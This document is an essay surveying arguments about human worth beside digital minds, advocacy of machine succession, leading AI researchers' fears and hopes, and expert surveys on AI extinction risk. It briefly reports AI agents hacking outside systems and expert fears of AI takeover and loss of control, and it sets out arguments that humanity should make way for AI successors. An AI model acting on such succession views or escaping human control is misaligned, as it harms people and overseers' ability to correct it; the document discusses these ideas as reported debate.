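An online critique, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, points out that the paper seems to confuse one digital mind outweighing a person with many digital minds doing so together. The distinction matters for human dignity, because a rescuer who saves ten strangers instead of one does not think any of the ten is worth more than the one. But if digital minds vastly outnumbered people and needed much less to live on, people could be equal to each of them and still lose every dispute over scarce resources.

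Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting those interests naively could be disastrous for humanity. They recommend deciding in advance what kinds of digital minds to create. Agar's argument supports the same precaution, since nobody has to meet the needs of a being they never create.

### The case for equal worth

People usually reject the idea that more capable people matter more. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him "lord of the person or property of others", though Jefferson violated this principle by enslaving hundreds of people. A newborn baby cannot do arithmetic and someone with advanced dementia may no longer be able to, but it would be wrong to conclude that they matter less than an accountant.

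Pope Leo XIV defends a religious version of this idea in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Catholic teaching about AI that the Vatican presented on 25 May 2026. He writes that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements", as well as any technical simulation, because they are called to a full life, which they find in relationships and in giving themselves to others (quoted in USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). If human worth comes from this calling, machines can't reduce it by outperforming people.

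Those who do not share the Pope's faith need another reason. They could say that a life matters because it can go well or badly for the one who lives it, or they could adopt Buchanan's threshold. On either view, most people would keep their worth even if machines became cleverer than them, though Buchanan's would need an addition to cover babies. Neither view applies only to humans, so a machine that could suffer, or take responsibility for its actions, might be our equal.

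Equal worth is harder to defend for people who think a human being counts for more than a sheep. They usually justify this ranking by pointing to human reason or self-awareness, so they cannot easily say that mental ability is irrelevant when comparing people with machines. They could solve the problem by no longer ranking people above sheep, which would also remove a step in Agar's argument.

Otherwise they need to explain why the last threshold lies just below human beings. Buchanan's explanation is that a being that can respond to reasons requires a different kind of treatment, because one has to reason with it instead of manipulating it like an object. It is hard to see what comparable change would follow if the being reasoned even better. This answer is plausible, but humans would be expected to favor it because it preserves their standing as the highest-ranking beings so far.

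### What would people do with their lives?

Someone could accept all of this and still feel useless. Kahane argues in *Importance, Fame, And Death* that the wish to be important is more than vanity, because importance can be a genuine personal good if it comes from making a positive difference through one's own actions. If machines made all the important differences, people would lose that good, which some had organised their lives around.

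Two readers disagreed about this in the comments on Aaronson's post about the unit distance proof. One asked what people would do with themselves once their intelligence was "literally unnecessary", and imagined shrivelling into nothing. The other replied that most people cannot prove or even understand advanced theorems, yet do not feel irrelevant. He was retired and content with books, films and video games, which shows that people can live happily without being the best at anything. But he also mentioned having been moderately useful to his employers and having helped to raise a son. A generation that had never been needed, because machines did the work, might find it harder to be content.

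In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher welcomes the automation of paid work because he thinks many jobs are bad for the people who do them and are getting worse. He is much more worried about automation in the rest of life. If machines made the scientific discoveries and solved the social problems, people could enjoy the results but could not claim them as achievements. They might become passive recipients of whatever the machines provided.

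Danaher compares two ways of avoiding this. In a "cyborg utopia", people would combine with machines to keep up with them. He sees some attraction in this but worries that it would prolong the competitive working life he hopes to escape, and that the technology may be a long way off. He prefers a "virtual utopia", with or without computer simulations, in which people would spend their time on activities with no great consequences for the outside world, especially games, and would develop skills, friendships and good character through them.

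Games are unusually hard to make obsolete. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole much more efficiently by carrying it, but that would not be golf. A robot that completes the course in fewer strokes does not spoil the game, because the golfer wanted to complete the course personally.

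Suits also raised the most troubling objection at the end of his book, where he imagines people in a world without needs deciding that a life of mere games is not worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than those built by computers, and start working again on scientific problems that were solved long ago. Danaher can reply that a difficult skill is worth having even if nothing depends on it, and many chess players would agree. But chess cannot replace the satisfaction a doctor gets from saving lives.

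Bostrom describes an even more extreme situation in *Deep Utopia* (2024). Under "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to do other things. Under "deep redundancy", most of those reasons disappear too. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill makes them just as fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge directly into their brain. Parents might wonder whether they should look after their children if a robot would do it better.

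Bostrom first argues that people could still enjoy themselves, since pleasure does not require a purpose. They could also have rich experiences of art and nature, and do things for their own sake. They could create a purpose, if they wanted one, by setting themselves a goal and banning shortcuts, like a climber who refuses to take a helicopter to the summit. Other purposes would come from relationships and traditions. For example, if your friend wants to hear a wedding speech written by you, a machine can't provide it, even though it might write a funnier one.

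A self-imposed rule is the weaker of these last two remedies. A novelist who gives up AI for a year knows that it could produce a better book at any moment, and may start to find the effort silly. The friend's request makes the person asked part of the goal, and gives them a real reason to act without pretending the machines don't exist. But it works only for people who have someone to ask them, and lonely people might turn to AI companions instead of each other. Games, friends and families would probably give most people enough to live for, but they would offer much less to someone who wanted to cure a disease, or to the mathematicians who hoped to prove the great theorems first.

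### Should people make way for machines?

Some writers think that machines would be worthy successors to humanity and that people should be glad to be replaced. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". In his book *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, goes further. It argues that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, they should arrange for humanity's extinction so that those beings could have the planet's resources.

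The best-known current defender of succession is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. He told Patel in 2025 that succession to AI or to enhanced humans is inevitable because no single authority runs the world, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton sees this as a transition from life that reproduces without understanding itself to intelligence designed by other intelligent beings. He said people can choose whether to be proud of AIs as their offspring or horrified by them.

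Sutton has been consistently enthusiastic. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents were several decades away and would be an "unalloyed good". In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles on 10 February, Sutton (2026) called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and urged people to embrace it with courage and pride. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he thinks some AIs should be more like citizens than tools, and that it would be unethical to treat powerful ones as slaves.

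Sutton's fourth step is less certain than he suggests, since individual intelligence explains only part of humanity's rise to power. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, and many inevitable things are bad. Patel accepted the four steps but objected that kinship does not guarantee a good future. The Nazis were human, he said, and people would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He thought people should try to give AIs good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents do with their children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel did not think so, but replied that this does not stop parents from giving their children a good education.

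It would be worse if the successors had no experiences at all. They might build telescopes and colonise the galaxy, but nobody would enjoy it. In terms of the earlier table, people would have given up their 100 units of good and got nothing in return. Even if the machines did have good lives, replacing people might not be an improvement. A world with both people and machines contains 10,000 units, whereas one with only the machines contains 9,900. Replacing people would increase the total only if machines could get more than 100 additional units from the resources people were using. Shiller assumes something like this, but a civilisation that could expand into space might easily have enough resources to leave people the Earth.

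The other main objection is that living people have not consented to being replaced. Sutton himself told Patel that change should be voluntary, and called this "a very important point". He also said it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. But that criticism applies at least as strongly to a company that builds humanity's successors without asking anyone else.

A defender of succession could answer that no generation gets to approve the next one. But parents do not normally expect their children to push them aside, and most live out their lives while the children gradually take over. Succession would be easier to justify if it happened in a similar way, with people choosing over several centuries to have fewer children and machines inheriting what they left. That would answer much of the objection about consent, but it would still be a terrible mistake if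 the machines felt nothing, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a machine feels anything.

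## How have leading AI researchers said the prospect makes them feel?

Leading AI researchers have reported both pride and horror at the prospect of machine successors, and Richard Sutton thinks people can choose which to feel. Some researchers fear that AI may kill people or take control of their lives. Some feel humiliated because a machine can do something they thought made them, or humanity, special. Others grieve for a future or a belief they have lost, feel guilty about having helped build the technology, or welcome it. The same person often reports more than one of these feelings, and a few have changed their work because of them.

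### Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter began thinking about minds and computers around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a whole program. Machines seemed so rigid that he expected none to come anywhere near a human mind for hundreds of years. He still argued that a computer could in principle imitate a brain, because a brain is a physical object, and he regarded philosophers who denied this as his opponents. He could defend the idea cheerfully because he did not expect it to happen in his lifetime or his children's.

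In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter later wrote that he did not feel particularly threatened, since the match had only shown that chess was more mechanical than people had realised.

Music upset Hofstadter much more. He had written that a program could compose like Chopin only if it had made its own way through the world and felt what that was like. Then the composer David Cope wrote EMI, a program that imitated the styles of famous composers. Hofstadter played one of its mazurkas on his piano. It did not sound exactly like Chopin, but it was coherent enough to trouble him deeply. At the Eastman School of Music, he asked an audience to tell a little-known Chopin mazurka from one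 by EMI, and many of the music theory and composition teachers got it wrong.

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former doctoral student, describes going with him to a meeting with about 20 Google AI engineers in May 2014. Several said that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had drawn them into the field. Hofstadter told them that he was terrified. He said EMI had threatened to destroy what he most cherished about humanity, and he found it horrifying to see people rushing ahead. He doubted Kurzweil's predictions of a Singularity but worried that only the dates were wrong, and he did not want his children to be "left in the dust". Mitchell took her quotations from a later interview with him, and writes that they match the content and tone of what he told the engineers.

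The engineers seemed baffled, and Mitchell was too. She eventually concluded that Hofstadter's main fear was that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be too easy to produce, not that machines would become too clever or too malicious. If a small chip could trivialise minds like Chopin's, he told her, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about." This is a different humiliation from losing to a superior rival, because a chess player who loses to a stronger opponent still has a difficult skill.

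By 2023 he felt humiliated in both ways. In a podcast interview released on 29 June, a few months after GPT-4, he said such systems might very soon be far more intelligent than people. He thought they could conceivably destroy humanity. Even if they didn't, he said, people would become "a very small phenomenon" beside something as incomprehensible to us "as we are to cockroaches". Part of him expected this within five years, part of him within twenty, and part of him had no idea. He could imagine accepting it if it took centuries.

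Hofstadter told an interviewer that he found the prospect terrifying and hated it. He thought about it practically every day, and it had depressed him in a way he had not experienced for a very long time. He described the collapse of his core beliefs as traumatic. The success of language models made him think the human mind might be less mysterious than he had believed when he wrote his books, and this made him feel "diminished". He felt like a flawed structure compared with machines that knew so much more and worked so much faster.

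He even wondered whether people ought to be eclipsed, because they forget things, confuse things and contradict themselves all the time. He did not want to say that they deserved it, but "it almost feels that way". The Decoder's report on the interview left out this hesitation, saying he felt humanity would soon be rightfully obsolete. The failings he listed are reasons to expect machines to surpass people, but he stopped just short of treating them as reasons why people should matter less.

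Hofstadter told the columnist David Brooks, for an article that *The New York Times* published on 13 July, that he felt jittery at almost every moment of the day and was lucky if reading, drawing or talking with friends could distract him. The same month, *The Atlantic* printed an essay in which he criticised GPT-4's attempt to write in his voice, so his fear of future AI evidently did not depend on admiring what current AI wrote.

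Hofstadter's fear had not faded two years later. In an email interview that Horgan (2025) published on 21 June as *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, he compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator for fun. He wrote that people might end up like "cockroaches or amoebas", having designed their own evolutionary successors. He also said that in about 1993 he had titled an essay "Who will be we, in 2493?", which asked whether machine descendants would count as "us". A few years later he changed the date to 2093, and in 2025 he was considering 2033, just eight years away.

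In that interview he called himself increasingly an artist. He played the piano every day, danced salsa, and was working on a second book of his visual art. He told Horgan that the pursuit of beauty had taken up most of his time for about thirty years, so it doesn't seem to be a retreat from AI.

Hofstadter has not accepted every claim about what chatbots are. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published Hofstadter's reply to someone who thought that conversations with language models confirmed one of Hofstadter's books. Hofstadter wrote that the two of them saw things "pretty darn differently". Yet he had told Brooks in 2023 that people would soon have to grant such machines some degree of consciousness. Either his view of chatbots has shifted or he distinguishes what they are now from what they may become, and his fear is compatible with both.

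### Feeling useless

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described a much milder humiliation. On Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, he said someone had emailed him a question he did not quite understand. He gave it to GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, and it answered perfectly. Altman said he felt useless compared with the AI at something he thought he should have been able to do, but that he got over it quickly and moved on to his next task.

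In February 2026 he wrote on X that he had enjoyed building an app with OpenAI's Codex until he asked it to suggest new features. He thought at least a couple of its ideas were better than his. He felt "a little useless and it was sad". He was also nostalgic for the present, though he was sure people would find better ways to spend their time and new ways to be useful to each other.

Altman had a commercial reason to tell both stories, because a product that makes its own chief executive feel useless sounds impressive, and OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks after the podcast. He may still have felt that way, and many people who use such tools at work will recognise the feeling. His experience differed from Hofstadter's in kind as well as intensity. Altman felt surpassed at particular tasks and expected to find other ways of being useful, whereas Hofstadter felt that the machines had changed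 what it meant to be human.

### Regret, guilt and fear for the family

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it if he had not. The headline of Prakash (2023), *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, said that he regretted his life's work, without the qualification. He no longer believed, as he once had, that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

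In June 2025 the podcaster Steven Bartlett asked Geoffrey Hinton how he felt about his life's work, and Hinton answered that the danger "sort of takes the edge off it". According to The Singju Post's transcript, he did not feel particularly guilty about developing AI forty years earlier, because nobody then expected it to advance so fast. Programs could do almost nothing, and researchers were trying to make them do a little more, not worrying about them taking over. But he was sad that the technology would not simply be a force for good, and felt he had a duty to talk about the risks. His defence is more convincing for the 1980s than for his decade at Google, when neural networks were improving rapidly, although for most of that decade he still thought the danger was far off.

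Hinton also told Bartlett that he had not come to terms emotionally with what superintelligence could do to his children's future. At 77, he expected to die before the worst of it, but he did not like to think about what might happen to his children, nephews and nieces. In another interview, reported by Fortune, he compared humanity to someone with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be sure that it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He meant the comparison to help people grasp the danger "emotionally". In the same interview, he estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will take over, which he called a wild guess.

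Hinton's mood has varied since then. In January 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it made him "very sad" to have put his life into something so dangerous when people were not taking the danger seriously enough (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention*). In an interview on 6 October, he said that a private briefing with US senators had left him slightly more optimistic, though he noted that those who came were already concerned about AI. *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that he now uses GPT in his research. When he discussed a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with it, it designed an experiment, ran the code and reported the results within minutes, which would once have taken him a week. In November, when Kennedy asked him whether AI might really exterminate humanity, he replied "matter-of-factly"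 that there was a significant chance (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026).

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, has written more about his own psychology than either of them. In a blog post of 12 August 2023, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio (2023) recalled that he had read about the dangers of AI but still believed that AI research was good for science and society. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or even centuries away, and he kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe.

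Bengio had known the arguments about AI risk for years, but he said in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that he did not take them seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. In another talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI and a Safer Path*, he described trying ChatGPT in January 2023 while his grandson Clarence played with his toys. ChatGPT gave him new evidence about the speed of progress, but being with his grandson seems to have made the risks feel urgent.

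Bengio told the BBC that May that he felt "lost", and that the situation was emotionally challenging for people in the field. He had already signed a public call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He then changed his research, and in 2025 launched LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that explains and predicts things without pursuing goals of its own. He explained his reasons to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, saying that he wants his children to have a future and a democracy to live in, and that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong is unacceptable to him.

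A conversation with Ray Kurzweil at a technology conference in 1998 left Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems uneasy. In April 2000 he published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. Joy had spent his career writing software and designing computers, and he felt responsible because he might be creating tools for building "the technology that may replace our species". He wrote that this made him feel very uncomfortable, and he proposed that people give up research into the most dangerous technologies.

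Few people noticed when I. J. Good changed his mind about the ultraintelligent machine. His 1965 paper on the subject began by saying that human survival depended on building one early. In 1998, when he was 81, he wrote a short autobiographical note in the third person for an award, saying he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. The writer James Barrat quoted the note in *Our Final Invention* (2013), four years after Good's death. The note clearly records a change of belief, but readers can learn little from it about how Good felt. The remark about lemmings could express despair or just dark humour.

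The neuroscientist Uri Hasson expressed a similar regret in a *New Yorker* article quoted in the blog post *The case for AI thinking* (2025). He worried that his field might succeed in explaining the brain, and said that trying to do so "may have been a colossal mistake for humanity". He compared AI researchers to the nuclear scientists of the 1930s, who were living through the most interesting time of their lives.

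### Calm, enthusiasm and irritation

LeCun expects machines to become more intelligent than people and looks forward to it. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he predicted that everyone would have a staff of AI assistants, perhaps smarter than they are. He argued that people should feel no more threatened by this than a manager does by talented employees, and said he had often worked with people smarter than him and thought it was wonderful. The Greek newspaper Proto Thema quotes him as saying that AI "may actually save humanity from extinction". In an October 2024 interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, he dismissed predictions that AI will cause extinction as "complete B.S."

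Hinton, like LeCun, compares the prospect to a boss with clever staff, but finds it much less comforting. He told Bartlett to imagine a dim chief executive, probably the son of the previous one, with a brilliant assistant. In the good scenario, the executive suggests things, the assistant makes them work, and he feels great without understanding that he is not really in control. In the bad one, she asks herself why the company needs him. Both men accept that AI would be more capable than the people it works for. LeCun's calm depends on AI continuing to take instructions, and Hinton does not know whether anyone can guarantee that.

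Sutton goes further than LeCun and welcomes the prospect of AI succeeding humanity, with pride as well as enthusiasm. He would be pleased with AI assistants even if they did not stay obedient.

Mitchell is calm for a different reason. In 2014 she thought human-level AI was more than a century away, and had found Kurzweil's books largely ridiculous. The Google meeting made her wonder whether she had underestimated the machines. But in a 2022 podcast she said she had always worried much less than Hofstadter about the Singularity, because computer hardware had improved exponentially while ideas about intelligence had not. In August 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she still argued that AI does not think or reason as people do. Her attitude is therefore weak evidence of how she would feel if she believed that machines were about to surpass people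 at everything.

When Riley asked Melanie Mitchell on 30 March how the AI boom had been for her emotionally, she called it surprising and disturbing (*Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Riley, 2026). She said she was no "AI hater" and that AI was an incredible way to understand intelligence, but that people were starting to trust machines too much and let them do their thinking, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had warned decades earlier. She enjoyed some of the public attention, but found it frustrating that more famous people got a bigger hearing for claims she considered wrong, such as that AI systems are sentient or scheming.

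In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper *Libération* dated 4 October, Cerf (2026) asked the machine-learning pioneer about a summer in which OpenAI's agents had hacked outside systems and fears of an AI apocalypse had spread. Jordan replied, "Totally frustrating." He called superintelligence a science-fiction term and thought it very harmful for such talk to dominate public debate, especially for young people. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan told Lehmann (2026) that same month why he thought the pessimists were wrong.

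Jordan's concern for the young has some support in Hinton's book *Smarter Than Us*, which opens with a letter from a mother whose teenage daughter was too frightened by his warnings to sleep. The American interviewer Margaret Hoover raised the letter with him in November, in a conversation translated in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). Hinton wants readers to demand regulation instead of despairing. He and Jordan could both be right, since a true warning can still terrify a child who can do little about it.

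### Inside the AI companies

Employees of AI companies see stronger systems than the public does, and many of them are worried. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter does not describe the signatories' emotions. Some may have signed out of fear, while others may feel calm but still prefer, as a precaution, that every company slow down together.

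In early September a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned of an existential threat. Within days, fears that AI would wipe out humanity were surging, according to *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), an NPR report of 15 September. Jordan told Cerf that many such employees are naive 25-year-olds who do no engineering and who know that resigning will attract attention and make them feel virtuous. He said they claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options. Jordan was guessing at their motives. Someone can enjoy attention and also be sincerely afraid, and even an employee who keeps valuable shares gives up a salary and a place in the most exciting work in the field.

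On 24 November, the news site Axios described more widespread unease in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Hinton told Hoover that insiders at large technology companies were very worried that superintelligence would arrive within a few years, when nobody knew how to control it. The two accounts agree, but neither gives the share of employees who feel this way. The most frightened people may also be the most willing to talk to a reporter or to a famous critic of the industry.

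The staff reportedly fear a loss of control. Axios did not describe them as feeling inferior to their models, though the OpenAI researcher who had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas may have come close to feeling that way.

### Fear is more common than humiliation

| Person | Fear of harm | Humiliation | Grief | Guilt | Welcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | Strong | Strong | For his beliefs about the mind | – | – |
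| Hinton | Strong | – | For his life's work | Some regret, but little guilt | For uses such as medicine |
| Bengio | Strong | – | Felt "lost" | Admits having looked away | – |
| Joy | Strong | – | – | Uneasy about his own role | – |
| Good | Expected extinction | – | – | – | – |
| Altman | – | Mild | Nostalgia for the present | – | Yes |
| LeCun | Rejects it | Rejects it | – | – | Yes |
| Sutton | – | – | – | – | Yes, with pride |

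A dash does not mean the person has never had the feeling. Altman, for instance, has warned about catastrophe on other occasions. Mitchell and Jordan do not fit the table because their main complaint is about other people's claims.

Most of the frightened researchers fear that machines will kill people or take control. Only Hofstadter and Altman clearly describe feeling smaller because a machine can do something better. Citing Hinton or Bengio as evidence that experts dread obsolescence can therefore be misleading. Both men would presumably be far happier with a superintelligence that surpassed everyone and did no harm, but a safe machine would do little to relieve the humiliation Hofstadter described at Google.

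The people who report regret or unease about their own part in AI had built some of the technology or helped to build it, though many other builders report no guilt. Hofstadter, who mostly wrote about minds, instead blames humanity collectively for playing with fire.

### Whose feelings reach the public?

Famous researchers choose whether to describe their feelings, and the pressures on that choice have changed. Bengio told University Affairs, in *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'*, that before 2023 many people were worried about AI but "didn't speak up for fear of being judged", so their silence would have looked like calm. Since then, expressing worry has become a way to get interviews and book deals, while researchers who feel much as they did ten years ago have little reason to say so.

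Interviewers also influence the answers. Bartlett asked Hinton how he would feel if he learned that his work had led to human extinction, and Hoover began with the sleepless girl. Riley suggested to Mitchell that the boom might have been uplifting or frustrating before she had said anything about it. Editors then shorten what people say. Hinton said part of him regretted his work, but the headline mentioned only the regret. The Decoder left out Hofstadter's "almost" when it reported that he thought people deserved to be eclipsed.

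Stories about private feelings are even less reliable. Bartlett told Hinton that a billionaire friend knew the head of a major AI company who privately expected a dystopia without work and did not care about the harm. Bartlett named neither the friend nor the executive, so nobody can check the story.

Most of these researchers are also over sixty and have had distinguished careers. They have more past work to regret than a graduate student does, and they would spend fewer years being unneeded. Few interviewers would think to ask a 25-year-old who has just started training as a researcher, who might feel less guilt than Hinton and much more fear of being useless.

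## How common are fear and hope among AI experts?

The AI researchers who describe their feelings in interviews are mostly famous and may not be typical. Surveys reach thousands of less famous researchers, but very few survey questions are about whether people feel afraid, sad or excited. Respondents mostly estimate probabilities, such as the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or make judgements, such as whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks or how much concern a danger deserves. A probability is a poor guide to how someone feels. Bengio finds even a 1% chance of disaster unacceptable, while somebody else might put the chance at 10% and not worry about it.

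### Early polls

In the early 1970s the British AI pioneer Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually "take over" human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, and 170 (31%) replied. They asked respondents to imagine machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 24% to "extremely good" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

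The 18% figure depended heavily on who replied. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance of catastrophe at 24% on average, while a group of the most cited AI authors put it at 8%. The conference group was also more likely to reply: 65% did, compared with 29% of the most cited authors.

### The survey of 2,778 researchers

A much larger survey took place in October 2023. For Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the population was everyone who had published the year before at six leading AI venues. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

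| Cause of the extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A few very high answers can raise the mean without changing the median, which is the middle answer. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45 and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, as in the real survey, but without the two highest answers the mean would be about 6%. It would therefore be misleading to say that the typical AI researcher sees a one-in-six chance of catastrophe. Quoting only the median would also be misleading, because between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10% or more. Hinton's guess of 10% to 20% for an AI takeover is well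 within the normal range.

In the table, respondents gave higher probabilities to humanity losing control of AI and being destroyed or disempowered as a result than to AI advances causing that outcome in any way. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways it could happen. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that many respondents gave rough impressions rather than calculated estimates. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked.

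Answers to another question show that many people were both hopeful and worried. Respondents divided 100% probability among good and bad long-run outcomes of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

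Critics questioned who had answered the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said such surveys probably attract junior people who get less email and people keen to make their voices heard. She was partly right. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. The figure was 61% for researchers in industry and 66% for women. However, only about 10% of respondents had previously thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners did not dominate the survey.

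The survey's age is now the more serious problem. In 2023, these researchers expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human help. Three years later, Claude proved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, with some guidance from Alpöge. People who were so surprised by the speed of progress might well give different answers about its dangers today. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 1,321 answers from 2023 as the human benchmark for 241 language models' answers to the extinction question.

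### What worries researchers most

A survey from University College London gives a very different impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) objected that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as prophets and hides their uncertainty. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and analysed responses from 4,260, about 4% of those invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

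When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. More people named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%). One of those worried about jobs expected massive unemployment and feared that "this time there may be no way out".

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answers "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the question allowed only one main worry, and people may name a harm they can already see over a worse one they think unlikely. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still write "misinformation". The 3% is a good measure of how many researchers put extinction first, but not of how many take it seriously, so it does not contradict the 2023 survey.

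Researchers also give scattered answers when they can choose more than one worry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts picked the three areas of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If their choices had been evenly spread, 12.5% would have picked each area. They most often picked weapons and cyberattacks (27%) and the centralisation of power (24%). The five-year limit would have discouraged them from choosing dangers they expected in the 2040s.

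O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. According to Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, 54% expected more benefits than risks, which leaves about 33% who thought the two were balanced.

Mixed views were even more common in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which had a response rate of about 8%. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 41% of the scientists were "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. About 21% were positive. Among the public, 21% were ambivalent and 4% were positive.

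### Excited or concerned?

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, came closer to asking about feelings. Between August and October 2024 it surveyed 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at any of 21 AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47% of these experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 15% were more concerned than excited. Most of the rest felt both equally. Among American adults, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned.

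About 20% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, while 46% thought this unlikely. Three-quarters expected AI to make people more productive, but only 22% expected it to make them happier. Among men, 53% were mainly excited about AI, compared with 30% of women. Because few women work in the field, the overall figures mostly reflect men's views.

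Pew's question is still an imperfect measure of feeling. "Concerned" can mean anything from being afraid to favouring stricter rules, and "daily life" suggests chatbots and customer service more than superintelligence. An engineer could be excited about better medical scans and also terrified of what AI might bring in 2035.

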